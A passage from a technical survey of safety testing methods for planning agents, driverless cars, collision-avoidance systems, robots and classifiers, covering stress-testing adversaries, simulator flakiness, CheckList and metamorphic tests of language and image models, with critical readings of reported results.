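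To judge how large a repair would be, Jain and colleagues also look for safe alternatives that differ from the tested policy at most $r$ times on any run. If one exists for $r = 1$, changing a single decision per run is enough to stay safe. The search starts with a budget of $r$ and deducts 1 each time the alternative departs from the policy. This limit can exclude very simple repairs. Suppose a truck is safe at the end of the road but would drive on under its policy. Staying put departs from the policy at every step, so it exceeds any finite budget.

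### TarjanSafe

All of this depends on deciding whether a state is safe. Jain and colleagues' most effective algorithm, TarjanSafe, works as follows when there is no limit on departures:

1. If the state is a failure or already has an "unsafe" label, return "unsafe". If it is a goal or has a "safe" label, return "safe".
2. Otherwise, try the possible actions in turn. For each action, check every outcome by the same procedure, and abandon the action as soon as one outcome proves unsafe.
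3. If an outcome leads back to a state that the search is still examining, accept it for now. An agent that goes round a loop forever without failing is safe.
4. If every action has an unsafe outcome, label the state "unsafe".
5. If some action passes, return "safe", but store the label only when it no longer depends on a state still under examination.

The last step prevents TarjanSafe from storing wrong "safe" labels. State B may look safe only because it leads back to state A. If A later turns out to be unsafe, a stored "safe" label for B would be wrong. TarjanSafe therefore checks the whole group of states that can reach one another before it labels any of them safe. It finds these groups with a method that Robert Tarjan published in 1972, hence the name.

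TarjanSafe settled almost all the test states within a fraction of a second. It found at least one fault in 86% of the unsafe runs, and nearly always exactly one. In the remaining 14%, either the starting state must already have been unsafe or the program must have run out of time or memory. Value iteration, a standard method that repeatedly updates a value for every state, almost always ran out of memory.

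Limiting the alternatives to one or two departures confirmed far fewer bugs, and did not confirm them faster, because it excluded the safe loops that the unlimited search found quickly. The limited search was usually faster at showing that no safe alternative existed within the limit, although one with more departures might still exist.

Schmalz and Jain (2026), in *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, later found tasks on which TarjanSafe is extremely slow. In one, the states are arranged in layers, where each layer doubles the number of paths and the last one leads back to the start. TarjanSafe can't finalize any label until the whole search ends, so it follows every path separately. With 30 layers, the task has 62 states and more than a billion paths.

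Working backwards from the failures avoids this and takes time proportional to the number of transitions. But a condition such as "the truck is past the end of the road" covers a separate state for every arrangement of the packages, and the program ran out of memory just listing these states.

Their own algorithm, iPI, starts with some policy and follows it through all its possible outcomes. When it reaches an unsafe state, it backs up and tries another action, and it labels a state "unsafe" if every action there has an unsafe outcome. It repeats this until it completes a round without reaching an unsafe state or labels the starting state unsafe. Each unsuccessful round labels at least one more state, so the number of rounds can't exceed the number of states. On scaled-up versions of Jain and colleagues' tasks, iPI and TarjanSafe were about equally fast. On safe states in a version of Flappy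 Bird that Schmalz and Jain designed to resemble the layered task, TarjanSafe's running time grew exponentially faster than iPI's.

### Why safety can be cheaper to check than cost

A program can prove that a state is safe by finding one policy that avoids failure, even if that policy only parks the truck or drives in circles. If the first policy it tries works, the program has to examine only the states that policy can reach. By contrast, to prove that a plan is optimal, a planner has to rule out every better plan.

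One better plan is also enough to confirm a cost bug. If Aras doesn't find one, the state remains undecided, because Aras may have missed it. By contrast, if TarjanSafe and iPI finish, they prove either that the state is safe or that it is unsafe.

Safety is also a narrower aim than the one the policy learned. A delivery policy has to get packages to their destinations without accidents, while the safety test checks only for accidents. If a program could quickly find an optimal plan for any task in a domain, nobody would need to train a policy for it. Testing safety can still be hard, because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. The quick results depend partly on tasks having safe loops nearby, and an aircraft that must land before its fuel runs out has no such loop.

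### What written rules add to a simulator

Mehta and colleagues' planner also needs the effects of each action, but it gets them by running the simulator. Written rules let a program do things that are difficult or impossible with a simulator alone. It can list every outcome of an action, including the rare ones, whereas a tester with only a simulator has to repeat the action many times and still can't know whether there are other outcomes. The program can also prove that a state is a dead end, derive which of two states is easier, and recognise when a run has returned to exactly the same state, which is how TarjanSafe detects safe loops.

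But someone has to write the rules, and the proofs apply only to the world that the rules describe. If the model of a truck leaves out ice, TarjanSafe may classify a state as safe even though a real truck would slide off the road from there. It would then count the accident as a fault in the policy, although no driver could have been sure of avoiding it.

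## Generating dangerous scenarios in driving, flight and robot simulators

Nobody can write complete rules for how pedestrians cross roads or how pilots respond to an alarm, so testers of cars and aircraft rely on simulators. Much of the danger in these simulations comes from what other people do after the episode starts. A test generator therefore has to choose their movements as well as the starting conditions.

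### Describing a scenario

Safety engineers describe a scenario at three levels, as Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) explain in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*. A functional scenario describes the situation in words, such as "a pedestrian crosses in front of the car". A logical scenario turns the words into parameters with permitted ranges, and a concrete scenario gives each parameter a value.

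*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) describes the pedestrian scenario with three numbers: the car's target speed, the pedestrian's speed, and how close the car gets before the pedestrian starts to walk. The combination matters more than any single value. For example, a pedestrian who waits 3 metres from the car's 2-metre-wide path and walks at 1.5 metres per second is in the path from 2 to 3.3 seconds after setting off. A car moving at a constant 10 metres per second hits the pedestrian if it was 25 metres away when the pedestrian set off. It passes in front of the pedestrian if it was 10 metres away, and behind if it was 40 metres away.

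A highway scenario in the same experiments is defined by 11 numbers, including the number of lanes, the number of other vehicles and how long one of them takes to cut in. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, mention a fuller six-layer scheme: road geometry, road furniture and rules, temporary changes, moving objects, environmental conditions and digital information. Their tests vary only the road geometry and the moving objects.

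The tester can fix all these values before the episode starts. A more flexible generator chooses the disturbances one step at a time, in response to the agent's actions. To keep the scene realistic, Lin and colleagues avoided intervening after the first action, but other drivers and the weather do change during a real journey. Choosing at every step is difficult because there are so many possibilities. In one of Feng and colleagues' experiments, each of eight nearby cars chooses among 33 actions ten times a second, which gives about 1.4 trillion combinations per step.

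### Adaptive stress testing

Reinforcement learning is one way to search for dangerous scenarios. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) keep the tested system's policy fixed and train a second agent, the adversary, to control the disturbances around the system. Disturbances are chance events in the environment, such as a gust of wind or another pilot's turn.

An adversary with enough freedom can nearly always cause a failure. For example, it can make an oncoming car swerve into the tested car's lane at the last moment. Lee and colleagues therefore look for the most likely series of disturbances that ends in failure. If $p(x_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability density of disturbance $x_t$ in state $s_t$, and $E$ is the set of failed states, the problem is

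$$\max_{x_0, x_1, \ldots} \prod_t p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to } s_{\text{end}} \in E.$$

The adversary's reward turns this into a task for reinforcement learning:

$$R(s,x) = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the episode ends in failure,} \\ -d & \text{if it ends without failure,} \\ \log p(x \mid s) & \text{at every earlier step.} \end{cases}$$

Here $R_E$ is a fixed bonus and $d$ is the miss distance, a measure of how far the episode was from failure. The miss distance lets the adversary learn from near misses before it has caused any failure. Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the third line gives a higher reward to more probable sequences of disturbances. Suppose three mildly unusual turns, each with probability 0.1, cause a collision. The logarithms of their probabilities add up to −6.9. If a violent swerve with probability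 0.00001, followed by two ordinary movements with probability 0.9 each, also causes a collision, the sum is −11.7, so the adversary gets a higher reward for the three turns.

If the bonus is large enough, the adversary first finds a failure and then uses the rest of the search to make that failure more likely. Its reward doesn't increase for a worse collision or a second kind of collision, so a tester who wants variety has to run the search from many starting conditions.

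### The aircraft study

Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision and tells them to climb, descend or level off. They counted it as a failure when two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

The US aviation authority supplied ACAS X as a compiled program, so the adversary could not inspect the program's internal state or reset it to a chosen one. Instead, the adversary chose a random seed at each step. The same sequence of seeds always reproduces the same encounter, so the adversary could return to an earlier point by replaying the seeds from the start. It used Monte Carlo tree search, which tries different seeds, completes each encounter at random, and returns more often to the beginnings that led to high rewards.

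The researchers drew 100 two-aircraft encounters from a statistical model of US radar data and ran 2,000 simulations of each. They found a near collision in 18 of the 100 encounters, and in 25 of 100 encounters with three aircraft. Random sampling with the same computing time found none in the two-aircraft encounters. The adversary chose the disturbances, and the initial positions already put the aircraft on course for a conflict, so these proportions are not failure rates. For the other 82 two-aircraft encounters, the search doesn't show whether a near collision was possible.

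Several failures depended on the simulated pilots' five-second response delay. In one, the two aircraft swapped altitudes during the delay, so the pilot who then obeyed an instruction to climb flew towards the aircraft above. Some three-aircraft failures exposed a flaw in the system's design. The aircraft coordinate in pairs, and in rare cases all three received conflicting messages, followed the same climb rate and never separated vertically. The development team already knew of this problem and was working on it.

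A differential version of the method runs two simulators with the same seeds, one with ACAS X and one with its predecessor, TCAS. It rewards the adversary when one system fails and the other keeps the aircraft apart. In 2,700 encounters, the search found failures specific to ACAS X from 10 starting conditions, and failures specific to TCAS from 22. This agrees with large random simulations, in which ACAS X reduced the probability of a near collision by 17–54%.

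The other system's success suggests that these failures were avoidable. But once the two systems give different instructions, the same seeds can produce different pilot manoeuvres, so some of the successes may have been luck.

### Dense reinforcement learning

Adaptive stress testing finds likely failures but doesn't estimate how often they occur. In 2023, Feng and colleagues combined an adversary with importance sampling to estimate the crash rate of a driverless car. The surrounding cars normally follow a traffic model based on recorded driving. At critical moments, a neural network sets the probability that the most dangerous nearby car makes an adversarial manoeuvre, such as cutting in. Each crash then receives the weight

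$$W = \prod_t \frac{P(u_t \mid s_t)}{q(u_t \mid s_t)},$$

where $P$ is the probability of the cars' manoeuvres $u_t$ in ordinary traffic and $q$ is their probability in the test.

Because the factors multiply, the adversary can't interfere all the time. A 400-metre drive at 30 metres per second lasts about 130 0.1-second steps, so if every step had a factor of 1.1, the weight would reach about 240,000, and a single crash could dominate the estimate. Restricting the adversary to a few moments and one car keeps most factors at exactly 1.

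Critical steps are so sparse that training is difficult, a problem called the curse of rarity. The dense method deletes every uncritical step from the training data and joins the remaining ones. To test this editing separately, the researchers trained two adversaries only to cause crashes, one on all the data and one on just the critical steps. The second learned to cause crashes using only 0.7% of the steps, while the first made no progress.

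For the 400-metre drive on a two-lane highway, reaching the chosen precision took 190 million tests with ordinary simulated traffic and an average of 91,000 with adversarial traffic. That is 2,100 times fewer tests, although crashes were about 20,000 times as common. The number of tests didn't fall as much as crashes rose because the weights were uneven, so the adversarial tests needed nearly 300 crashes to reach this precision, compared with about 30 for plain sampling.

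Feng and colleagues compared the results with 234 million ordinary episodes, and the rates of every type of crash agreed within the precision of the test. This is strong evidence for the method in that simulator. In more complicated traffic, the method has the same weakness as any importance sampling. If a crash requires two cars to behave strangely at once and the adversary controls only one, the other still has to do so by chance.

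### Adversarial drivers and adversarial weather

Later researchers gave adversaries more direct control. Falsification is the search for an episode that violates a formally stated requirement. In *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios*, Chang, Vargas and colleagues (2026) trained an adversary to steer and accelerate a car ahead of several cars using adaptive cruise control. The adversary succeeded if two of the cars behind it violated their safe distance from each other while it kept its own. They compared this method with cross-entropy search, which gradually shifts its random samples towards failures. The table adds a count per hour, calculated from the average simulation times.

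| Scenario | Method | Failures per 1,000 simulations | Seconds per simulation | Failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-lane platoon | Cross-entropy | 528 | 3.6 | 528 |
| Single-lane platoon | Reinforcement learning | 104 | 7.3 | 51 |
| Multi-lane highway | Cross-entropy | 118 | 2.2 | 193 |
| Multi-lane highway | Reinforcement learning | 155 | 7.2 | 77 |

Chang and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as more efficient on the multi-lane highway, which is true per simulation, but cross-entropy search found two and a half times as many failures per hour. They also conclude that the learned adversary drives more realistically, because its behaviour was statistically closer to a normal driver's, but in both scenarios the difference between the methods was smaller than the variation between repetitions.

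Weather is another possible adversary. Yang, Beck and colleagues (2024), in *GENESIS-RL*, leave the traffic alone and let a neural network adjust fog, rain, standing water and the position of the sun in CARLA while a car drives. The network sees the view from the car's camera. At each step it earns

$$r_t = e^{-\text{IoU}} + \ln(1 + 500\,\alpha_c + 100\,\alpha_p).$$

IoU measures the overlap between the objects' true outlines and the ones the car detects. Of the other two terms, $\alpha_c$ is the car's speed in a collision and $\alpha_p$ is its speed when it is within 5 metres of the car in front. Each is zero otherwise.

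The first term rewards poor detection, but it never exceeds 1. At 10 metres per second, the adversary earns about 6.9 per step when the car follows too closely, and about 8.7 when the car crashes while also too close. Because the reward accumulates, two steps of tailgating earn more than one step of collision. The adversary may therefore choose weather that makes the car follow too closely for a long time.

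In 50 test scenes on a map not used to train the network, the car committed more serious violations than in clear or randomly changing weather. Yang, Beck and colleagues identify three kinds of collision: the car never detected the vehicle ahead, detected it and then lost track of it, or detected it too late to stop. This classification helps guide repairs, since better braking would not help a car that never detected the obstacle.

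### Language models that propose scenarios

Unlike an adversary trained from scratch, a language model starts with general knowledge of rooms, roads and obstacles from its training text. Hodge and colleagues use two language models, both small enough to run on a laptop, to write tests for a simulated robot. The robot has to visit up to 20 numbered tiles around a circular room in the right order without hitting obstacles. It learned to do this by reinforcement learning across 15 million random scenarios.

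The program works in a loop:

1. The first model reads descriptions of the room, the robot, the safety requirements and the task, and writes four scenarios as structured text.
2. The second model criticises them, and the first revises them. The researchers chose a separate critic because a model that reviewed its own work tended to approve it.
3. Ordinary software checks the format, and the simulator runs each scenario 50 times, since the robot's actions are partly random.
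4. If the robot completes at most 45 runs, hits obstacles more than 24 times, or reaches fewer than 75% of the tiles on average, the program asks for similar scenarios. Otherwise it asks for something unlike the recent ones.

The obstacles don't move, so the feedback changes the next scenario and not the current one.

Hodge and colleagues compared 512 scenarios from the loop with 512 from each of two random generators. The robot completed 82.0% of the runs with one to ten random obstacles, and 79.6% with five to ten. It completed fewer runs in the language models' scenarios and collided more often. But the language models usually chose ten obstacles and 20 tiles, the highest numbers allowed. If the robot handled 99% of tiles correctly, it would complete 90% of ten-tile scenarios and 82% of 20-tile ones. A random generator that always used the maximum numbers would have been a fairer comparison.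 Without it, we can't tell how much the models' layouts contributed to the lower completion rate and extra collisions.

The robot typically earned more reward in the language models' scenarios even though it failed more often, which puzzled the researchers. The number of tiles may also explain this. The robot gets one point per correct tile, so a scenario with 20 tiles offers more points than an average random one.

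One of the most difficult scenarios, a dense cluster of obstacles near the robot's starting point, led to 144 collisions in 50 runs. What appears to be a revised version is described as having fewer obstacles near the start, to improve "reliability". Collisions fell to 89, but the robot ran out of time in 15 runs, up from two. Revising a scenario to help the robot works against a search for failures. The description of another scenario mentions "learnability", which also suggests that the models sometimes designed training exercises instead of tests.

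The written descriptions let engineers group failures by theme, such as clusters near the start. However, a model writes each description before the simulation runs, so it records what the scenario was supposed to test, and the robot may have failed for another reason. The model also did not always follow the rules in the prompt, and some scenarios contained more than the ten permitted obstacles.

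### Keeping scenarios realistic

A generated crash can be uninformative because no driver could have avoided it or because it would almost never happen. Either problem can occur without the other. A child running out from behind a parked van may be likely but impossible to avoid. A sober driver suddenly reversing on a motorway is unlikely, but other drivers could often avoid the crash. The oracles that compare an agent with a reference policy test whether a crash was avoidable. To judge how likely it is, the tester needs a model of how the world behaves.

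Feng and colleagues trained an adversary only to cause crashes, without such a model. It controlled the eight cars nearest the tested car and received 20 points for each crash. In one scenario, it coordinated three cars to surround the tested car and force a collision. Independent drivers could end up in those positions by chance, but the reward did not account for how rarely that would happen.

Likelihood terms discourage such scenarios, but they can also make the search miss real dangers. Adaptive stress testing multiplies the probabilities of successive disturbances as if they were independent, given the current state. If the average driver swerves in 1% of seconds, ten swerves in a row are assigned a probability of $10^{-20}$, and the adversary will avoid them. But if one driver in 10,000 is drunk and swerves in half of all seconds, ten in a row have a probability of about $10^{-7}$,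 which is ten trillion times higher. The model can avoid this mistake only if its state includes the type of driver.

The adversary also can't vary anything that the simulator holds fixed. In the ACAS X study, the sensors had no noise and the pilots always obeyed after a fixed delay, so the search could not have found a near collision caused by a faulty altitude reading or by a pilot who ignored an instruction. On the other hand, the simulator left out the early warnings that alert pilots to nearby traffic. Lee and colleagues point out that this makes sudden manoeuvres towards another aircraft even rarer in reality than the model predicts.

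A traffic model based on recorded driving has a similar gap. If the recordings contain no car driving the wrong way, the model may give this event a probability of zero. Importance sampling then gives the event a weight of zero, so it adds nothing to the estimated crash rate, even if the agent crashes every time it occurs.

Some researchers use fixed limits instead of probabilities. To keep the weather natural, GENESIS-RL can change each weather setting by at most 5% of its range per step. But at that rate, fog can go from nothing to its maximum in 20 steps of a 512-step episode. If the sun's direction covers the full circle, the sun can move 18 degrees in a single step. The limit also doesn't account for how often a given combination of fog, rain and low sun occurs, and it rules out some real abrupt changes, such as driving out of a tunnel into sunlight.

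Chang and colleagues require the adversary to keep a safe distance, which prevents it from ramming another car. But this requirement also excludes one of the most common accidents, in which the adversary brakes hard and the car behind runs into it.

### Repeating a test in the same simulator

Even a realistic scenario can fail because of an error in the simulator. The simplest check is to run it again. Testers call a test "flaky" if it can both pass and fail when nothing has changed. According to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026), Osikowicz and colleagues found that a third of the driving scenarios they ran in CARLA were potentially flaky, because of bugs and the graphics software, among other causes. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) put the share of flaky tests at 1% to 5%, depending on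 the definition of failure. The two figures come from different sets of tests, and "potentially flaky" may be a looser standard.

*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists physics calculations, image rendering and programs running in parallel as other sources of variation. The tested system can also be random, as when a lift controller uses a genetic algorithm to assign lifts. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) points out that CARLA doesn't record how many of the requested pedestrians and vehicles it placed. Two runs of the same configuration could therefore have different traffic without the tester noticing.

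Flakiness can be especially harmful to a search. If 2% of harmless tests fail because of a glitch, a campaign of 2,400 tests would report about 48 false failures, and a genetic algorithm would use them as parents for new tests. Rerunning each failed test five times and keeping only those that fail at least three of those reruns would remove nearly all the false failures. But it would also discard 94% of the real hazards that cause a crash in one run out of five.

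The tester must therefore find out where the variation comes from. If other drivers behave differently from run to run, a crash in one run out of five is a real risk. If the images arrive late because the computer is busy, the crash is weak evidence of a fault in the car. Repeating runs can also take a long time. The CARLA scenarios in the 2025 study lasted about 13 minutes each, so five more runs of one failure would take over an hour.

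### Running the same scenario in another simulator

A failure that recurs in every run can still result from a consistent error in one simulator's physics or images. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) ran the same lane-keeping software on the same 70-metre road with three bends in three simulators. The car stayed in its lane in Udacity and left it in Donkey and BeamNG.

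A failure counts as valid if it occurs in all three simulators. On average, 47% of the failures found by searching in a single simulator were valid. A search that ran every road in two simulators at once, and favoured roads on which both gave similarly bad results, raised the figure to 70%. An older method, which searches each simulator separately and then combines the results, reached 65%.

Agreement between simulators makes a failure more credible, but all three could share an error. Requiring agreement can also discard real failures, such as a skid that occurs in only one simulator because the others don't model how tyres lose grip.

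SimFusion treats one detailed simulator as the standard and pairs it with a simple one. The simple simulator runs 1.8 to 4 times faster, partly because it provides the obstacles' positions directly instead of generating sensor data. Across 592 scenarios, the two simulators produced the same pass or fail result 78.5% of the time for one driving system, Autoware Mini, and 62.3% for another, FrenetiX. Most of the matching results were passes. Both simulators reported a failure in only 1.7% of scenarios, so at most 7% of the scenarios that failed in either simulator failed in both.

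Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues used these results to train a classifier that predicts whether the simulators will agree. During a search, SimFusion runs a scenario in the simple simulator if agreement is likely, and in the detailed one otherwise. The table shows the average number of failures per search that were confirmed in the detailed simulator.

| Scenario | Simple simulator only | Detailed simulator only | Surrogate model with detailed simulator | SimFusion |
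|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | 17 | 76 | 164 | 247 |
| Car cutting in | 0 | 129 | 88 | 177 |
| Highway lane change | 6 | 16 | 37 | 44 |

They attribute the improvement to the classifier, but their control experiment suggests that it was responsible for only part of it. With FrenetiX, SimFusion found 22% more failures than a version that chose the simulator at random. Random choice would therefore have found about 36 failures in the highway scenario, more than twice as many as the detailed simulator alone.

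SimFusion also misses failures. The researchers reran a sample of tests that had passed in the simple simulator, this time using the detailed one, and 20% of the pedestrian tests and 16% of the highway tests failed. These missed failures matter more to someone who wants to claim that a region of the scenario space is safe than to someone collecting failures to fix.

### Real vehicles in virtual traffic

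Even a detailed simulator may not match the real world. *SensoDat* (2024), which presents a dataset of simulated driving tests, notes that drones behave differently in simulated tests and in the real world. Developers of driverless cars usually combine simulation with tests on closed tracks and public roads, but they cannot repeat thousands of collisions with a physical car to check the simulator's results.

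Feng and colleagues avoided physical collisions by testing a real car in virtual traffic. A Lincoln MKZ running Autoware, an open-source driving system, drove around two empty test tracks in Michigan while a computer simulated other cars and adjusted their movements to its position. When a virtual car cut in, the real one had to brake or swerve. With the adversarial traffic, estimating the crash rate to the chosen precision took 156 tests on a highway track and 117 on an urban one. For so few tests to be enough, at least about one in six would have to end in a virtual crash.

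They estimate that ordinary traffic would have required more than 20 million tests on each track, so the method was about 100,000 times faster. Nobody could check this with the real car, because 20 million one-minute tests would take 38 years. The accuracy of the track results therefore depends on the traffic model and on the comparison with ordinary traffic in simulation.

The set-up tests the car's real brakes, steering and delays. It tests perception less directly, because a real laser scanner can't detect a simulated car. The collisions that GENESIS-RL caused in CARLA, where the car failed to detect the vehicle ahead in bad weather, would be hard to reproduce this way.

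## Testing classifiers and language-processing models

A driving system relies on a classifier to recognise the car ahead, and testers can check that classifier separately, one image at a time, without any traffic. They can test a program that sorts customer reviews in the same way. Each test takes milliseconds, so testers can run hundreds of thousands of them. But every wrong answer is a failure, because a classifier has no later step in which to recover.

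The hard part of testing classifiers and language-processing models is knowing the right answer for each input. Someone has to label each photo or review, and edge cases are rare, so a collection of labelled examples contains few of them.

### CheckList

Researchers usually measure a language model's accuracy on labelled examples that they held back from training. These examples tend to come from the same source as the training data and have the same gaps. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, proposed a different method, CheckList, which borrows from software engineering. CheckList is a grid. Each row is a language ability, such as vocabulary, negation, names, the order of events or resistance to typos. Each column is one of three types of test:

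- A minimum functionality test is a set of simple examples with known answers.
- An invariance test changes an input in a way that should not affect the answer.
- A directional expectation test changes an input in a way that should move the answer in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one.

A minimum functionality test can check how a classifier that labels tweets about airlines as positive, neutral or negative handles negation. The tester writes the template "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" and lists words for each slot. Five negations, eight verbs and ten things give 400 sentences, such as "I didn't love the food", and the classifier should label all of them negative. Google's commercial system failed 76.4% of tests of this kind.

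For an invariance test, the tester changes a place name in a real tweet. The predicted sentiment should stay the same, because missing a flight from San Jose is no better or worse than missing one from Denver. Ribeiro and colleagues counted a failure only if the predicted label changed and its probability moved by more than 0.1.

For a directional test, they added a phrase such as "You are lame" to the end of a tweet. The classifier failed if its positive score rose by more than 0.1. A rise from 0.30 to 0.45 is a failure, but a rise to 0.35 or no change is not.

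Invariance and directional tests are forms of metamorphic testing, so they work on unlabelled tweets. But a classifier that called every tweet neutral would pass all of these tests, so the tester also needs minimum functionality tests.

The table shows failure rates for three commercial systems in November 2019.

| Test | Type | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple opinions ("I despised that aircraft") | Minimum functionality | 4.0% | 15.0% | 2.8% |
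| Negated criticism ("The food is not poor") | Minimum functionality | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% |
| Negation at the end ("I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't") | Minimum functionality | 100% | 90.4% | 100% |
| Different place name | Invariance | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Two neighbouring letters swapped | Invariance | 5.6% | 10.2% | 10.4% |
| Added insult | Directional | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% |

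These failure rates don't measure how often the models fail in ordinary use, because Ribeiro and colleagues chose tests with high failure rates for publication, and real customers probably write fewer awkward negations than a template does. For example, two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, correctly labelled 91.5% and 93.9% of film-review sentences that contained a negation. But they failed 74% and 30% of template sentences in which neutral words separate the negation from the praise, such as "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great". Most negations in film reviews are apparently easier to classify than these.

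Ribeiro and colleagues also tried CheckList with the team behind Microsoft's system, which had already been through many rounds of customer complaints and fixes. In a five-hour session, the team thought of about 30 tests, ran about 20 and found many bugs they had not known about.

In a more controlled study, 18 people each spent two hours testing a model that detects duplicate questions. Six worked without help, six received the list of abilities, and six received both the list and the template software.

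| Average per person | No help | List of abilities | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Examples per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Abilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs that seemed worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

The list accounted for most of the improvement. With templates, participants wrote 40 times as many examples per test but found only 0.7 more bugs on average, which is less than the variation within each group. They seem to have struggled mainly to think of what to test. Participants rated the bugs themselves, but another person who rated them later gave nearly the same totals.

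### The same kinds of test on later language models

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, collected 191 metamorphic relations from earlier papers. They tested 36 of them on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2, which newer models have since overtaken. In about 560,000 tests, the models' answers violated the relation 18% of the time on average. The rate was 12% for answering questions about a text, 25% for classifying sentiment, and 32% for identifying how two people or things in a text are related.

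In one test, GPT-4 had to decide whether a description of a man playing music implied that he was performing. It correctly found that the description left this open, since he could have been playing at home. After a paraphrase, it decided that he was performing.

The researchers checked 937 of the broken relations by hand, and only about 60% were real errors. If that sample was typical, the models' real failure rate on these tests was about 11%. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) explains where the false alarms come from. A paraphrase or a typo can accidentally change the meaning, as when a typo turns "not" into "now" and reverses "the food was not good". Two different answers can also both be acceptable. Cho and colleagues used another neural network to score the similarity of free-text answers, and that network makes mistakes too.

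The tests also miss many errors, which Cho and colleagues could count because their texts already had labels. In sentiment analysis, the model misclassified the original text in 18% of the tests, but the relation broke in fewer than a third of those. A model that misclassifies a review often misclassifies the altered version in the same way, and an invariance test detects only inconsistency. In another 22% of tests, the model classified the original text correctly but the relation broke, so comparing that answer with the label would not have revealed a problem.

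Language models can also write the tests. In *AutoTestForge*, Xing, Ma and colleagues (2025) estimate that a person needs about an hour to write five to seven templates. They instead prompt a language model to produce the templates, the words for the slots and the expected labels. The model scores the fluency of its own templates, and the program keeps only those that score at least 9.5 out of 10. CheckList's software then fills in the slots, and several classifiers vote on whether each label is correct. The tests exposed errors in 31% of sentiment cases on average.

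Voting removes some wrong labels, but it is least reliable on edge cases. In 2019, all three commercial systems misclassified nearly every sentence with a negation at the end, so a vote among them would have rejected the correct labels.

### Changing an image without changing its label

Testers check an image classifier for invariance by altering an image in ways that should not change its label. For example, a photo of a car still shows a car after a two-degree rotation or with light rain added. If the classifier's label changes, at least one of its two answers is wrong. *DILLEMA* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes two tools that test driving software this way. DeepTest, an early tool, rotated and blurred images or changed their brightness, and its successor, DeepRoad, used a generative network to add fog and snow.

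A large enough change alters the right answer. A handwritten 6 is still a 6 after a rotation of ten degrees, but after 180 degrees it is a 9, and a classifier that labels it as a 9 is correct. At some angles in between, people would disagree about which digit it is. The limit depends on the image, since an 8 is still an 8 upside down.

Let $T_\theta(x)$ be the image $x$ after a change of strength $\theta$, and let $\theta^*(x)$ be the strength up to which people still give it the original label. If the classifier $f$ labels $x$ correctly, it makes an error whenever

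$$f(T_\theta(x)) \ne f(x) \quad \text{for some } \theta \le \theta^*(x).$$

A different label beyond $\theta^*(x)$ does not show that the classifier is wrong. A program can set $\theta$, but finding $\theta^*(x)$ takes human judgement. Using one cautious limit for all images avoids judging each one and prevents false alarms, but it leaves out the hardest valid images, which lie close to $\theta^*(x)$.

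### Tests drawn by generative models

DILLEMA, the tool by Baresi and colleagues, makes larger changes than a rotation. It has four main steps:

1. A captioning model describes a photo, for example as a grey car on a foggy street.
2. A language model picks out details that can change without affecting the label, such as the colour and the weather.
3. The language model suggests alternatives and rewrites the caption, which might now describe a red car on a snowy street.
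4. A diffusion model draws the new scene and keeps the outlines of the original.

Baresi and colleagues derived 125,000 test images from ImageNet, a collection of photos in 1,000 categories. Three classifiers mislabelled between 42% and 53% of them, compared with 1.5% to 5.3% of the original images. The error rates on the original images are suspiciously low. ResNet18, the weakest of the three classifiers, normally mislabels about 30% of ImageNet's validation images, so the real increase is probably smaller than it looks.

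Human assessors found that only 1 of 300 randomly chosen images was invalid, meaning that it no longer matched its label. But among 100 images that ResNet18 had mislabelled, 17.3% were invalid. Some difference is to be expected, because a good classifier will not label a drawing as a car if it no longer shows one, so invalid images are more likely to appear as failures.

But this cannot explain the whole gap. ResNet18 mislabelled 53% of all the images. If 17.3% of those were invalid, the random sample should have contained about 28 invalid images, but the assessors found one. This may be because they answered different types of question about the two samples. The higher figure is more relevant to a tester examining failures.

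DILLEMA also redrew driving scenes, and pedestrians remained in only 11 of the 13 scenes on which the assessors agreed. A network that labels every pixel had an error rate on pedestrians 34 percentage points higher in the redrawn scenes. Some of these errors may be failures to label pedestrians who were no longer in the scene.

Other tools search for failures by altering the input to a generative model, which turns a list of numbers into an image. They change the numbers until the classifier gives the wrong label. Invalid images have been a problem for years. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) reported that automated checkers accepted 84% of the images from five generators, though some no longer had the expected label. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) notes that the checkers agreed with people at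 most 78% of the time.

In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) asked two people to judge each image that had fooled a classifier. The table shows which generator produced the most usable tests for each type of image when the search could make large changes. A generative adversarial network (GAN) learns to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones.

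| Images | Best generator | Mislabelled by the classifier | Valid according to both people | Valid, with the original label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | GAN | 96 | 67 | 42 |
| House numbers | GAN | 83 | 30 | 15 |
| Small colour photos | Diffusion model | 87 | 54 | 37 |
| Teddy bears | Diffusion model | 87 | 82 | 46 |
| Pizzas | Diffusion model | 73 | 73 | 63 |

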